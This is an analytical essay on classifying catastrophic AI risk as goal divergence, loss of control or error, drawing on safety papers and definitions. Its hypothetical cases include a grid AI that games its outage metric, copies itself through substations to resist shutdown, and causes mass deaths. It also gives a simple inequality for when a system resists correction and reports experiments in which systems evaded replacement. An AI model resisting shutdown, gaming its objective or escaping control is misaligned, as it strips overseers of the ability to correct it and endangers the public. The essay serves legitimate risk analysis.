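# Goal Divergence, Loss of Control and Catastrophic Error as Mixed Categories of AI Risk

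## The three labels and the argument about them

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the word "catastrophe" to mean the deaths of millions of people or humanity's permanent loss of its ability to direct its own future. People who worry about such an outcome often group their fears under three headings: an AI system might pursue goals that nobody intended, people might lose control of it, or it might make a disastrous mistake. One argument against treating these as three kinds of catastrophe is that a single disaster can come under all three headings.

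In an invented case, a group of utilities trains an AI system to run a continent's power grid. The engineers want to minimize the number of people without electricity, but their scoring software mistakenly counts an outage only where a meter is still sending reports. During training, the system learns to keep *reported* outages low, and the easiest way to do that is to black out whole districts, including their meters. It also spreads copies of its control software through the substations, because the count could rise if it were interrupted. When the engineers notice, their shutdown commands have no effect. Several million people die in the January cold. The system had a goal that nobody meant to give it, people could not stop it, and the disaster began with a mistake in the scoring.

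People often divide AI risk into these three categories, but the list doesn't seem to be any particular author's. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reviews more than twenty published classifications of AI risks, and none of those whose headings it lists has exactly these three. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, comes fairly close with misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. So the argument is against a common way of talking, and it needs to define terms that people usually leave vague.

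### What the words mean

Goal divergence means that an AI system pursues goals that the people who built or directed it did not intend. Most of the literature calls this misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), defines misalignment in nearly the same way and adds that it arises despite good human intentions.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, though definitions differ on how long this must last. It is different from goal divergence, because a program with a badly chosen goal may still shut down when its owner tells it to.

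A catastrophic error is a mistake, by an AI system or by the people building or running it, that leads to catastrophe without anyone or anything aiming at the harm. In the grid case, the system aims at a low number and the deaths are a by-product, so the disaster counts as a catastrophic error. If the system had aimed to kill people, the disaster would not count as one, even though the engineers would still have made a mistake.

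Misuse means a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. It is missing from the three-part list and the grid case.

How much the labels overlap depends on how they are defined. Shah and colleagues define them more narrowly than the everyday list does. They use "misalignment" for harm that a system *knowingly* causes against its developer's intent (on a very generous reading of "knowing"), and "mistake" for harm that follows from outputs whose consequences the system did not foresee. A single act by a system therefore cannot be both, though the everyday list does not rule this out. The grid disaster would presumably count only as misalignment, since a system able to run a continent's electricity would know which districts were dark. The engineers' slip would not count as a mistake, because the term covers only the system's own mistakes. Someone who adopts these definitions needs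 a different example to show misalignment and mistake together, perhaps a longer story in which the system does several things.

The argument also uses terms for the points of a causal chain. Chin takes his from risk-management standards, in which an event is an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances" and a consequence is the outcome of an event. His definitions include no separate term for a state, which here means a set of circumstances for as long as it lasts. Suppose a driver brakes on ice and hits a pedestrian. The ice is a cause, and the moment when the tyres lose their grip is an event. The slide that follows, during which turning the wheel does nothing, is a state. The pedestrian's injury is the outcome.

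### The argument in steps

1. The three labels belong to three different questions. "Goal divergence" tells someone why the system acted as it did, "loss of control" what condition people were in with respect to it, and "catastrophic error" what happened.
2. Answers to different questions do not compete, so one disaster can carry two of the labels or all three. The grid disaster carries all three.
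3. Separate kinds have no members in common. The labels therefore do not divide catastrophes into separate kinds.
4. Anyone who simply adds the probabilities of the three labels may count the same possible catastrophe more than once, so the sum need not be the probability of a catastrophe.

The move from step 1 to step 3 relies on an old rule of logic. Stock's 1888 textbook *Deductive Logic* gives just two rules for dividing a class into smaller classes: the division must rest on a single basis, and the parts together must cover the whole. The basis is the respect in which the members differ. One can divide people by where they live or by temperament, but a list that mixes the two will put some people in two classes.

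Frické's *Logical division*, a 2016 encyclopedia article, explains the purpose of the rule, drawing on J. J. Toohey's 1918 handbook. One of Frické's examples is a library scheme for education that sorted learners into teenagers, adults, older persons, parents and housewives. The first three categories are based on age, the fourth on family relationship and the fifth on occupation, so a woman of forty who keeps house and has a child fits in three places. Such a list might work for a time. Toohey's example mixes nationalities with trades, which causes no trouble until somebody has to classify a French artist. With a single basis, the classifier knows in advance that no such overlap can occur. The grid disaster likewise fits more than one category in the list of AI fears.

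Stock points out, however, that a division can mix its bases and still keep its classes apart, as when triangles are sorted into scalene, isosceles and equiangular. The first two classes depend on sides and the third on angles, yet no triangle belongs to two of them (if "isosceles" means exactly two equal sides), because a triangle with three equal angles also has three equal sides. Step 2 therefore does not follow from step 1 alone. It also needs a case of overlap, which the grid story is meant to provide. One coherent story is enough to show that the labels *can* overlap, but it is no evidence of how often they would, and the practical weight of step 4 depends on that frequency.

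Hardly anyone who fears goal divergence and loss of control believes that the two never occur together. That would have to be true for the AI labels to be like the triangles, mixed in principle but exclusive in fact. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that the literature quite often describes loss of control in close relation to misalignment, although they think people can lose control in many other ways too.

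Classes can also overlap when a division uses only one basis, so Stock seems to go too far in thinking that overlap always shows that two bases have been mixed. Another of Toohey's faulty lists, which Frické repeats, divides magazines into scientific, literary and mathematical. The basis is subject matter throughout, but the classes overlap because Toohey counts mathematics as a science. This matters for the AI list because the tags "cause", "state" and "event" are open to dispute. The engineers' slip, for instance, is both an event and the cause of everything after it. Rejecting the tags would not make the sum valid, though, because step 4 requires only that the labels overlap, whatever the reason.

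### Several questions, several lists

Frické says the rule has a "somewhat indefinite status" today. Biologists gave up on classifying living things this way, partly because members of a species often have overlapping characteristics but none that all of them share. He thinks logical division works best with classes that people make up for a purpose, such as income bands for taxpayers or the stock of a shop. The classes in a list of AI catastrophes are surely of this kind, so whoever writes the list can choose one basis and keep to it.

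Or to choose several and keep them apart. Frické describes a jeweller who sorts rings by price and then sorts the same rings again by gemstone. Each ring gets one place in each scheme, and an expensive diamond ring is no problem for anybody. Librarians call this faceted classification. Applied to the fears about AI, it gives something like this:

| Question | Entry on the three-part list | Some other possible answers | The grid disaster |
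|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the system act as it did? | Goal divergence | It did what a malicious user asked; it had the right goal and misjudged the facts | It sought few reported outages instead of few outages |
| In what condition were people? | Loss of control | They could still stop the system | Shutdown commands had no effect |
| What happened? | Catastrophic error | Someone carried out a deliberate attack | A scoring slip ended in mass death |

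The three-part list takes one entry from each row and leaves out the rest, so it has gaps as well as overlaps. Suppose a person tells an obedient system to design a lethal virus and then releases the virus. The system had no goal that its user did not share, the user could have switched it off at any moment, and nobody made a mistake. None of the three labels fits this catastrophe, so the list also breaks Stock's rule about covering the whole. A total built from the three probabilities could be too high because of the overlap or too low because of the gap, and nobody can tell which without further information.

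A defender of the list can fairly reply that nobody offered it as a division in the logician's sense. Shah and colleagues write that their own four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and they mention a misaligned system that gets a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They aim to group risks that call for similar remedies, and overlap does little harm to that aim. An engineer who finds that the grid system needs both a better goal and a working off switch should supply both. The reply seems right, but a defender who makes it grants step 3, and it doesn't answer step 4, because anyone adding up the probabilities needs exclusive classes, whatever the list's writer intended.

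### Sorting by cause

A recent pair of forum posts on AI alignment proposes an addition: a set of risk classes based on causes, which would sit beneath the existing lists of bad outcomes without replacing them. The complaint there is that the usual headline risks describe what failure would look like at scale and leave out why it would arise. Faced with a list of terrible end states, people naturally reach for more monitoring and more restrictions, whatever the source of the trouble. The posts put forward five classes of defect inside an AI system:

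- The system represents its goals badly, or extends them wrongly to new situations.
- It does not reliably respect limits on its own behaviour.
- It has a shallow or incoherent picture of how the world works.
- It misjudges its own abilities and its own effects.
- It is inconsistent with itself over time or from one setting to another.

On this proposal, a malicious user or a careless regulator makes things worse but is not a root cause. This keeps all five classes at the same point in the chain, which the three-part list fails to do, but it also pushes misuse to the margins. The proposal does not separate kinds of catastrophe, and is not presented as doing so. One defect can contribute to many disasters, and most of the disasters that people discuss would need several defects together. A system that copies itself without permission, for example, might combine a misgeneralised goal with weak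 respect for limits, as the grid system did. The proposal may well be a better guide to what needs fixing inside a system, but when used for counting it still puts the grid disaster in two categories, compared with three on the older list.

Grey and Segerie run into the same difficulty with a more conventional scheme, which separates why a risk arises from how bad it gets. CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition*, an earlier version of the chapter, explains that any cause can combine with any severity. Misalignment might lead to a global catastrophe from which humanity recovers, or systemic failure (harm from the way AI interacts with other complex systems, with no single party at fault) to one from which it never does. Grey and Segerie sort causes by who or what is primarily responsible: people who use AI for harm, the systems themselves, or the interaction of many actors. They acknowledge that these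 categories overlap as well. For instance, misuse can cause misalignment when someone corrupts the training process.

Sorting disasters by cause does not automatically give each one a single place, because a disaster can have any number of causes, whereas a learner has only one age. Frické counts any simple basis as a single basis if it guarantees exclusive classes. "Cause" on its own fails that test. "The first departure from safe operation" might pass it, at least where people can agree on what came first. In the grid case, the first departure was the mistake in the scoring, so the disaster would go under error, although most people who heard the story would probably file it under misaligned goals.

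## How misuse, goal divergence and error can each lead to loss of control

The engineers lost control of the grid system because a scoring mistake gave it the wrong goal, and that goal gave it a reason to copy itself where nobody could reach it. People could also lose control of a system without a scoring mistake or a wrong goal. Someone might deliberately put a system beyond anyone's control, or a fault might disable the controls of a system whose goal is good.

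### Three routes

Suppose an extortionist is using an AI agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps with little supervision, to blackmail hospitals, and he wants it to continue even if the police arrest him. He gives it money, rented servers and permission to copy itself. He tells it to ignore every later order to stop, including his own, and then destroys the passwords. The agent does exactly as he asked. Two weeks later it is running in nine countries and nobody can call it off.

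*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) names deliberate release as one way people could lose control of AI. It cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as signs that agents can already act with considerable autonomy and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. It also reports that some scientists fear such systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". Its description covers error as well as misuse, because a hobbyist could release an agent out of curiosity, meaning no harm, and still cause a disaster.

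Misuse also does not lead to loss of control by itself. A thief who steals a model and keeps it obedient has taken control from the developer, but a person can still stop the system. Control is lost only if the user also gives up the power to recall the system, as the extortionist did, or wrongly believes that he has kept it. The second case involves error as well as misuse.

Goal divergence also needs a further step, because a system with the wrong goal is out of control only if it avoids correction. The usual argument for expecting this is that correction would replace the system's goal, and by the standard of the goal it has now, the replacement is a loss. Say that resisting lowers the chance of correction by *r*, that correction would cost the system *L* (measured in whatever it is trying to maximize), and that resistance costs it *k*, including the risk of provoking something harsher.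 A system that picks the action with the best expected score will resist when

*rL* > *k*.

Suppose that spreading copies of itself through the substations cuts the grid system's chance of being corrected from 60% to 10%, and that correction would add four million reported outages. Spreading the copies then prevents two million reported outages on average, so the system will do it unless doing so would add more than two million.

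The inequality is crude, but it shows that the argument works only if the system takes into account that people might correct it, has some means of preventing them, and gives too little weight to accepting correction for its own sake. Designers who could reliably build in that weight (a very large *k*) might get the rest of the goal wrong and still be able to switch the system off. The inequality does not require the rest of the goal to be wrong, however. A system that had the same goals as its designers, apart from accepting correction, would have the same reason to resist whenever it judged that they were making a mistake. Whether that counts as goal divergence depends on whether the designers meant the system to accept correction, and presumably they nearly always would.

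Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which present-day systems used their limited ability to undermine control, for instance to avoid being replaced. They treat these results as early evidence about separate components of the problem. They judged that, as of July 2026, systems were still not capable enough for a real loss of control.

An error can have the same effect without any resistance from the system. For example, a technician updating the grid software might revoke the wrong credentials, so that the shutdown command reaches only a test copy. The live system has the goal its designers intended and would stop if it received the command. Until someone repairs the link, people have no more control over it than over the system that hid in the substations, though they are much more likely to regain control. An error during training can also give a system the wrong goal, and any later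 loss of control then happens through goal divergence.

### A powder keg and a spark

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts most of this into a two-part model. The first part is what the paper calls a state of vulnerability, which it compares to a powder keg. In this state, a system has, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and authority to cause loss of control once something sets it off. People can create this state by installing a powerful system somewhere critical, perhaps because competitors are doing so, or the system can create it by getting round the limits placed on it.

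The second part is the catalyst, which they limit to malfunctions. Some malfunctions are misalignment. They call the rest "pure malfunction", where a system stops working as intended even though its goals are fine. They give a harmless example from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 language models. When asked what a certain rare string of letters referred to, a model explained the word "distribute".

Stix and colleagues think that most paths out of the state of vulnerability end in loss of control. They argue that even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could show in advance that a system would never malfunction in service. They add that every change to the system or its surroundings brings the danger back, so "every deployment is a roll of the dice". Safeguards might hold off the danger, but people might not know whether the safeguards were working, or why.

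The conclusion seems too strong for the argument. If each deployment carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, a hundred deployments carry a 63% chance of at least one. But if engineers learn enough from each deployment to halve the risk of the next, the total never exceeds 2%, however many there are. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate the risk, so they cannot say which case is closer. The near certainty that any complex software will malfunction also doesn't imply that a malfunction will cause loss of control. A model that explains the wrong word has malfunctioned, for example, but that would lead to loss of control only in unusual circumstances.

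### Does something have to malfunction?

In the same paper, Stix and colleagues call malfunction a necessary condition for loss of control. The extortionist's agent looks like a counterexample because nobody can stop it, even though it pursues the goal he gave it and the software works as he intended. The case therefore involves neither misalignment with him nor pure malfunction.

One possible defence relies on their definition of a misaligned system as one that departs from what humans intended, "including its developers and/or deployers". If the extortionist downloaded the model from a company that never wanted it used for blackmail, the agent departs from the company's intentions. This defence fails if the extortionist built the model himself. It would also make every misuse of somebody else's system a case of misalignment, leaving little reason to keep the two terms separate.

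Stix and colleagues discuss misuse only in two footnotes, which say that it could be one way misalignment or pure malfunction comes about and leave the details out of scope. This places misuse before the catalyst, which is right for a saboteur who corrupts training data so that a system acquires a bad goal, but not for the extortionist, because nothing has to go wrong after he launches the agent. His choice both creates the state of vulnerability and acts as the catalyst. An agent that runs for years will no doubt malfunction at some point, but people will have lost the ability to stop it years earlier.

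More narrowly, though, people who want to keep control of a system they run will probably lose it only if the system or the arrangements around it malfunction. This uses "malfunction" more broadly than the paper, which applies the word to the AI system. The technician who revoked the wrong credentials, for example, broke the link to a system that was working properly. Stix and colleagues may have had only well-meaning operators in mind, since they write mainly for policymakers who have to decide where to deploy AI.

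### Four ways for control to fail

Chin and colleagues begin with people and what they are trying to do. Being in control, on their account, means being able to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then reliably attaining them. Someone in control must be able to choose goals and change them. They also need a working control loop, which means they can sense what is going on, decide what to do and intervene. Their means must have enough "variety", a term from cybernetics for the capacity to cope with whatever the surroundings produce. Finally, the parts of the operation must have goals that fit the goals of the whole. Control can fail at any of these points:

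| What fails | An example involving AI | A possible first cause |
|---|---|---|
| Setting or changing goals | A system runs somewhere remote, or on a blockchain, and its owner cannot turn it off | Deliberate release, or poor planning |
| The control loop | Inaccurate facial recognition misleads the police | Error |
| Variety | Fake evidence arrives faster than courts can check it | Misuse |
| Fit between goals | A system pursues something its deployers did not want | Goal divergence, error or sabotage |

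The examples come from Chin and colleagues, but the last column does not. It is included because their list describes where control breaks, whereas the three routes describe why. Misuse or error could break control at any of the four points; for example, either a vandal or a careless electrician can blind a sensor.

Goal divergence belongs mainly in the bottom row, which covers far more than AI systems that pursue their own goals. Chin and colleagues include the Mars Climate Orbiter, though most people would call its loss a mistake. NASA lost it because ground software used imperial units instead of metric. The rows also overlap, as the paper acknowledges. The Challenger disaster, in which a rubber seal failed in the cold, looks like a lack of variety if one accepts the decision to launch that morning, but like a conflict between the goals of launching quickly and launching safely if one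 questions it.

Chin and colleagues' definition easily accommodates the deliberate release that gives Stix and colleagues difficulty, but it is broad. Under it, a court can lose control of its caseload even though every AI tool involved obeys its user, and Chin and colleagues conclude that people have been losing control in this sense for a long time. The term is therefore of little use to anyone worried about catastrophe unless one specifies who lost control and at what level. Chin and colleagues insist on specifying both. In one of their examples, a lorry driver who steals his load is in control of the lorry, but his employer has lost control of the delivery.

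### Capability, propensity and opportunity

A third way to analyze the routes is to ask whether a system has the capability, propensity and opportunity to undermine people's control. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues discuss the first two. The capabilities they list include evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks. By propensity they mean how often, and why, a system uses such abilities. Opportunity corresponds roughly to what Stix and colleagues call deployment context (where a system works), affordances (what it can reach) and permissions (what it has authority to do). For example, an agent without access to an email account cannot send emails, even if it can write them well.

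The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies loss of control under malfunctions and puts malicious use in a separate category. The two can overlap, because a malicious person can supply the capability, propensity and opportunity that loss of control requires. An extortionist could choose a capable model, train it to ignore orders to stop, and rent servers to run it.

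Only propensity is in doubt. If the word means what a system tends to do without being told, an obedient agent has no propensity to evade control, and the extortion case does not count as loss of control. If it means what the system tends to do in its actual circumstances, including its instructions, the agent has a strong propensity to evade control. The broader meaning seems better for assessing risk, because the hospitals are no safer when the agent evades the police on instruction.

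The technician's mistake is harder to fit into the three conditions. That system had no propensity to undermine anybody's control and needed no special capability, because it kept doing its job after the link broke. So the three conditions describe systems that *take* control from people. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also include cases in which people passively give up control, and the most important conditions in those cases are presumably about the people.

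### Each without the other

Losing control need not end in disaster. Chin and colleagues give the example of a driver who skids on a wet road, recovers, slows down and arrives safely. They also write that the Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, and probably reached New York, but the iceberg opened five. People can lose control of part of a system and still control the whole, but it can be hard to tell in advance how many parts they can lose. An AI agent that nobody can stop over a long weekend, but that only relabels holiday photographs, is in this sense out of control and almost harmless.

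Stix and colleagues would call that "Deviation", their name for mild cases, rather than loss of control. They sort cases by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. "Bounded" loss of control begins around the level of economic damage at which the United States government treats an event as national, and "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. When they say that malfunction can trigger loss of control, they mean these two kinds, so loss of control without serious harm is impossible by their definition. They would describe the same weekend agent with a different term. At the other extreme, if humanity permanently lost control of everything that mattered to it, that would be a catastrophe in the sense used here, even if nobody died.

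Misuse can easily end in catastrophe with control intact, as with the obedient system that designed a virus. Error is harder to classify. Suppose a health ministry uses an AI system to calculate the dose of a new vaccine, and the system misplaces a decimal point. The ministry gives the vaccine to eighty million people in a month, and the damage to their hearts appears only after a year. Throughout that month, any official could have overruled the system or turned it off. If control means the ability to direct, correct or stop a system, the officials had it, but they had no reason to use it because they had no sign that the dose was wrong. Chin and colleagues would probably say that the ministry's sensing had failed and that it had therefore lost control of its real goal of protecting people.

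Their definition still allows for some disasters without loss of control, since it requires only that people can *reliably* attain their goals. A ministry with excellent checks and one piece of terrible luck would still count as having been in control. Whether catastrophic error usually involves loss of control depends a good deal on whether being able to correct a mistake includes being able to notice it. The officials could certainly have stopped the vaccinations, so it seems odd to say that they had lost control of the AI system, but it seems equally odd to say that everything was under control.

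### Whose intention counts

The discussion so far has treated misuse, goal divergence and error as distinct starting points, but some writers doubt that they are. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, discusses a common way to distinguish them by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators did not. In an accident, those in power did not want it, and it happened through error.

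Grace then describes Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy and would make the difference between his business struggling and thriving. Bob suspects that if everybody buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as businesses run petrol vehicles while believing in climate change. The systems eventually devote all the resources in the universe to keeping 21st-century companies nominally successful. This was misalignment, because the future follows the AI systems' own values. It was also misuse, because Bob knowingly preferred this future to one in which his business did worse. And perhaps lawmakers never meant to leave such a decision to people like Bob, in which case it was also an accident. Grace concludes that an outcome need not come from any one party's values, because this one required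 both Bob's choice and the AI's.

The misuse part is the weakest, because misuse has to be deliberate. Bob foresaw the outcome and put up with it, but he was not trying to bring it about. That leaves goal divergence, a slow loss of control and, quite possibly, errors by legislators, so the categories still overlap, but less than Grace describes.

Krueger (2023) makes a similar complaint in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk). He believes most of the danger is structural, like climate change, with companies racing each other and cutting corners. "Accident" makes this sound unforeseeable, which he thinks excuses people who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

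Several commenters replied that "accident" carries no such excuse. Steven Byrnes pointed out that everyone speaks of the accident at Three Mile Island, and that the official commission that used the word assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger defended the distinction itself, arguing that if an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most mental work as well as people can) does something terrible, its developers either intended it or did not. He also gave a rule for mixed cases. If a would-be dictator builds an AGI and cannot make it obey, the result counts as an accident, because what the dictator wanted made no difference to what happened.

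Krueger asked in return whether "intend" meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that they could have predicted it. That distinction separates Bob from the extortionist, and the question is not settled in the comments. Krueger held that a known side effect is not an accident. On that view, an intention-based split needs at least one more category, for people who foresaw the harm and went ahead.

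Byrnes gave his own example, in which two countries fight a war with an AGI on each side. The generals want help winning, even at the cost of innocent lives, and each AGI does what its generals want. Together, the two AGIs kill everybody. Byrnes would call this neither an accident nor misuse, and he agreed with Krueger that those two words do not divide the possibilities well. He still thought there was a "pretty solid" line between an AGI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does something they never wanted. Krueger objected that the designers in this war hardly intended the end of humanity. Byrnes answered that he had meant their intention to win the war, and that unclear cases were not central to his concerns.

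They seem to have been talking about different intentions. The generals in Byrnes's war intended what their systems did, but not how the war ended. Bensinger's would-be dictator intended neither his system's behaviour nor the outcome, although he did intend a lot of harm. The extortionist intended both the blackmail and that nobody could stop it. What a developer intended a system to do can determine whether there was goal divergence. It can't determine whether a disaster was misuse, because that depends on what harm somebody was aiming at. Nor can it determine whether there was loss of control, since each general might have been able to switch off his own AGI until the last day but could not switch off the other's.

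## Whether the labels name a cause, a state and an event

The argument against the three-part list is that it mixes categories, because goal divergence is a cause, loss of control is a state and catastrophic error is an event. But cause, state and event are also a mixed list. States and events are kinds of thing, whereas being a cause is a role. A state or an event can also be a cause, just as a dentist can also be a neighbour. A defender of the list could therefore fairly object, before considering anything else, that the argument has the same fault.

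### Kinds and roles

Philosophers commonly distinguish states from events by how they occupy time. Zeno Vendler's paper *Verbs and Times* (1957) treats knowing and possessing as states, which hold for a period without going through stages. Winning a race happens at a moment, and so does losing an object, which is one of Vendler's examples.

Philosophers disagree more about whether a state can be a cause. Donald Davidson discussed the question in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) while arguing that people's beliefs and desires cause their actions. He noted that people often name states as causes, as when they say that a plate broke because it had a crack. He thought such an explanation works only if some event also happened, since a cracked plate can sit on a shelf for years. Other philosophers are more willing to call the crack itself a cause. Either view creates a problem for the argument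 about AI. If states can be causes, the labels "cause" and "state" are not mutually exclusive. If they can't, goal divergence is not strictly a cause, because it is a state.

Goal divergence has to be a state if it resembles what the literature describes. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity, roughly a tendency to behave in certain ways. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent presumably had this tendency before anyone moved the coin, but nobody could have seen it, because going to the coin and going to that place required the same movements. The tendency was an effect of the training, and it could have been a cause of harm if the agent had been running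 something more important than a game.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) give goal divergence another role, as an indicator. Their Institute for Security and Technology report, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, lists goal misgeneralisation, the fault in the coin experiment, as one of seven indicators that a system may be moving towards loss of control. An indicator need not cause what it indicates, just as a falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, but a bad goal might well help to cause a loss of control.

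"Loss of control" is ambiguous in the same way as "loss of sight", which can mean going blind or being blind. It can mean the state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, or the change that put them in that state, which is the loss in Vendler's sense. Writers use both meanings. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a "hypothetical state" and later write of progression towards a "Loss of Control event". "Hypothetical" presumably means only that it has not happened yet. They also expect loss of control to emerge gradually, so there might be no day on which anyone could say that control had been lost, even if everybody agreed ten years later that it had.

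The change can also happen outside the AI system. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, wherever he is. Similarly, people lost control of the grid software when the technician revoked the wrong credentials, although the software itself had not changed.

The label "event" doesn't cover every kind of error, though it looks the safest of the three. "Error" can also mean the state of being wrong. The engineers made their scoring error in an afternoon, but they were then wrong for months about what their system was counting. They also never tested the system with the meters switched off, and it is awkward to call that mistake an event because it was a failure to act.

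The label "catastrophic error" describes an error by its result, so it refers to both the mistake and the deaths that follow. When the mistake is made, nobody can know that it is catastrophic, just as a doctor may not know whether a wound is fatal while the patient is still alive. The other two labels do not include a result, since a system can have the wrong goal, or be beyond anyone's control, without a catastrophe following. Asking which of the three is most likely therefore compares disasters with conditions that may or may not lead to disasters.

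### What the definitions define

Gruetzemacher (2026) observes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the field has no generally agreed definition of AI loss of control. The field also disagrees about what kind of thing the term names. Bengio and colleagues define it as a *scenario* in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, which covers both the change and the state after it. In their chapter on the subject, they add that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", whereas in their glossary they require "no clear path to regaining control".

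The chapter's test and the glossary's can give different results. Suppose the engineers could stop the grid system by cutting power to every data centre on the continent for a month. The case would pass the chapter's test because regaining control would be extremely costly, but fail the glossary's because there would be a clear path to doing so. If there were a cheap remedy that nobody had thought of, the results would be reversed. Gruetzemacher depends on the chapter's wording because he plans a response only for the costly cases and thinks the impossible ones have to be prevented in advance. He calls them all "incidents", although one of his examples is the gradual decline of a society that relies on AI for so long that it loses the skills to survive without it.

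The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI concerns an *ability*. In the wording that Stix and colleagues quote, the risk comes from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The wording does not require the loss to last. Stix and colleagues argue that it arguably covers things that have already happened, as when a coding system wiped a company's production database after someone had explicitly told it to change nothing. They think the Safety Report's definition leaves such cases out because the users regained control easily. (They were comparing the Code with the 2025 edition, whose wording survives in the 2026 glossary.)

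If the database case counts, the Code's definition comes very close to goal divergence. Users can hardly direct a system *reliably* if it is pursuing something they don't want, even if they can switch it off. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a fuller extract from the Code, which lists misalignment as something from which these risks may emerge. The Code seems to treat misalignment as a source of loss of control while defining loss of control so that misalignment nearly guarantees it.

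Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which a system departs from its authorised constraints to the point where the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results. The web page for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* opens with a shorter version, "a state in which an AI system diverges from authorized constraints". The shorter version leaves out the condition about the operator, so it would also cover a system that breaks a rule but stops as soon as someone objects.

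Barrett and colleagues also report a view they attribute to Francesca Gomez, that loss of control is a harm in itself. On this view, losing control over an AI system does people psychological harm worth preventing whatever happens next. Barrett and colleagues say that writers more commonly treat loss of control as leading to a hazardous state, from which harm may follow. Both views can be right at different scales. Losing control of one company's chatbot is mainly bad for what it might lead to, but humanity's permanent loss of control would be both a state and the catastrophic outcome.

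The broadest definition is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the United States. Under the bill, a loss-of-control scenario is one in which a system does any of these things:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- alters its operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
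- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals different from the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

Goal divergence is therefore enough for loss of control under the bill, so nobody who uses its definition can treat the two as separate dangers. Read literally, the definition also covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200. The word "otherwise" may mean the drafters intended every item to involve harm to humanity, which would be more sensible, but the sentence doesn't make this clear.

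The bill also has no clause about whether people can still stop the system. This produces some odd results when one applies the definitions to particular cases:

| Case | People lose an ability | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | The bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding system wipes a database against orders, and its users then stop it | Arguably yes | No | Yes |
| A technician revokes the wrong credentials and repairs the link next day | Yes | No | Apparently not |
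| An extortionist builds an agent that obeys him and that nobody can recall | Yes | Probably yes | Arguably not |
| The grid system hides copies of itself in the substations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Broadly, the bill's definition covers systems that misbehave, while the first two cover systems that people cannot control. Only the grid case clearly satisfies all three. This difference matters when counting scenarios. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for scenarios involving loss of control and accepted any that could reasonably fit at least one of four definitions, including the bill's. Forty scenarios qualified, and these could have included one in which a system merely had the wrong goal.

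Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" also varies in meaning outside AI, even within a single safety-critical industry. In the nuclear industry, it can refer to a chain reaction that ends in an explosion or to a mislaid radioactive source.

### The vocabulary of safety engineering

Barrett and colleagues try to bring some order to this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers already use in safety-critical industries. It models a system as a control loop. A controller, who may be a person, sends commands to a process and gets information back from it. The controller also has a *process model*, meaning a set of beliefs about how the process works. Barrett and colleagues take their main terms from the method's handbook:

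- A loss is a harm that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable.
- A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough.
- An unsafe control action is a command, or a failure to give one, that can lead to a hazard. The controller might also give the right command at the wrong time, or keep it up for too long or not long enough.
- A loss scenario, or causal scenario, describes how all this could come about. The underlying reasons in it are causal factors.

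In STPA, a hazard has to be a state, but a causal factor can be of any kind, because the term describes only its role. STPA therefore avoids the confusion in "cause, state and event". But its definitions do not carry over to other documents. The Safety Report's glossary, for example, defines a hazard as an event or activity rather than a state.

The grid disaster fits the STPA terms fairly easily:

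| STPA term | In the grid disaster |
|---|---|
| Loss | Several million people die |
| Hazard | Whole districts have no electricity |
| Bad surroundings | It is January |
| Unsafe control action | The engineers leave the system running for too long |
| Command not carried out | The engineers order a shutdown and nothing happens |
| Causal factors | The scoring slip, the wrong goal, the silent meters, the hidden copies |

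Goal divergence and the engineers' error both belong in the last row, where Barrett and colleagues also put them. One entry in their table describes an AI system whose goals differ from the intended ones, and which complies with commands only when they support its goals or don't interfere with them. They classify this as a failure of the *controller's* process model. The people in charge believe they have trained the system to do one thing, but their tests cannot distinguish that from another, so they leave the system in operation when they should stop it. The entry therefore includes both a wrong goal and a human mistake about that goal. If the engineers had known what the grid system was really minimizing, they would presumably never have connected it to the grid.

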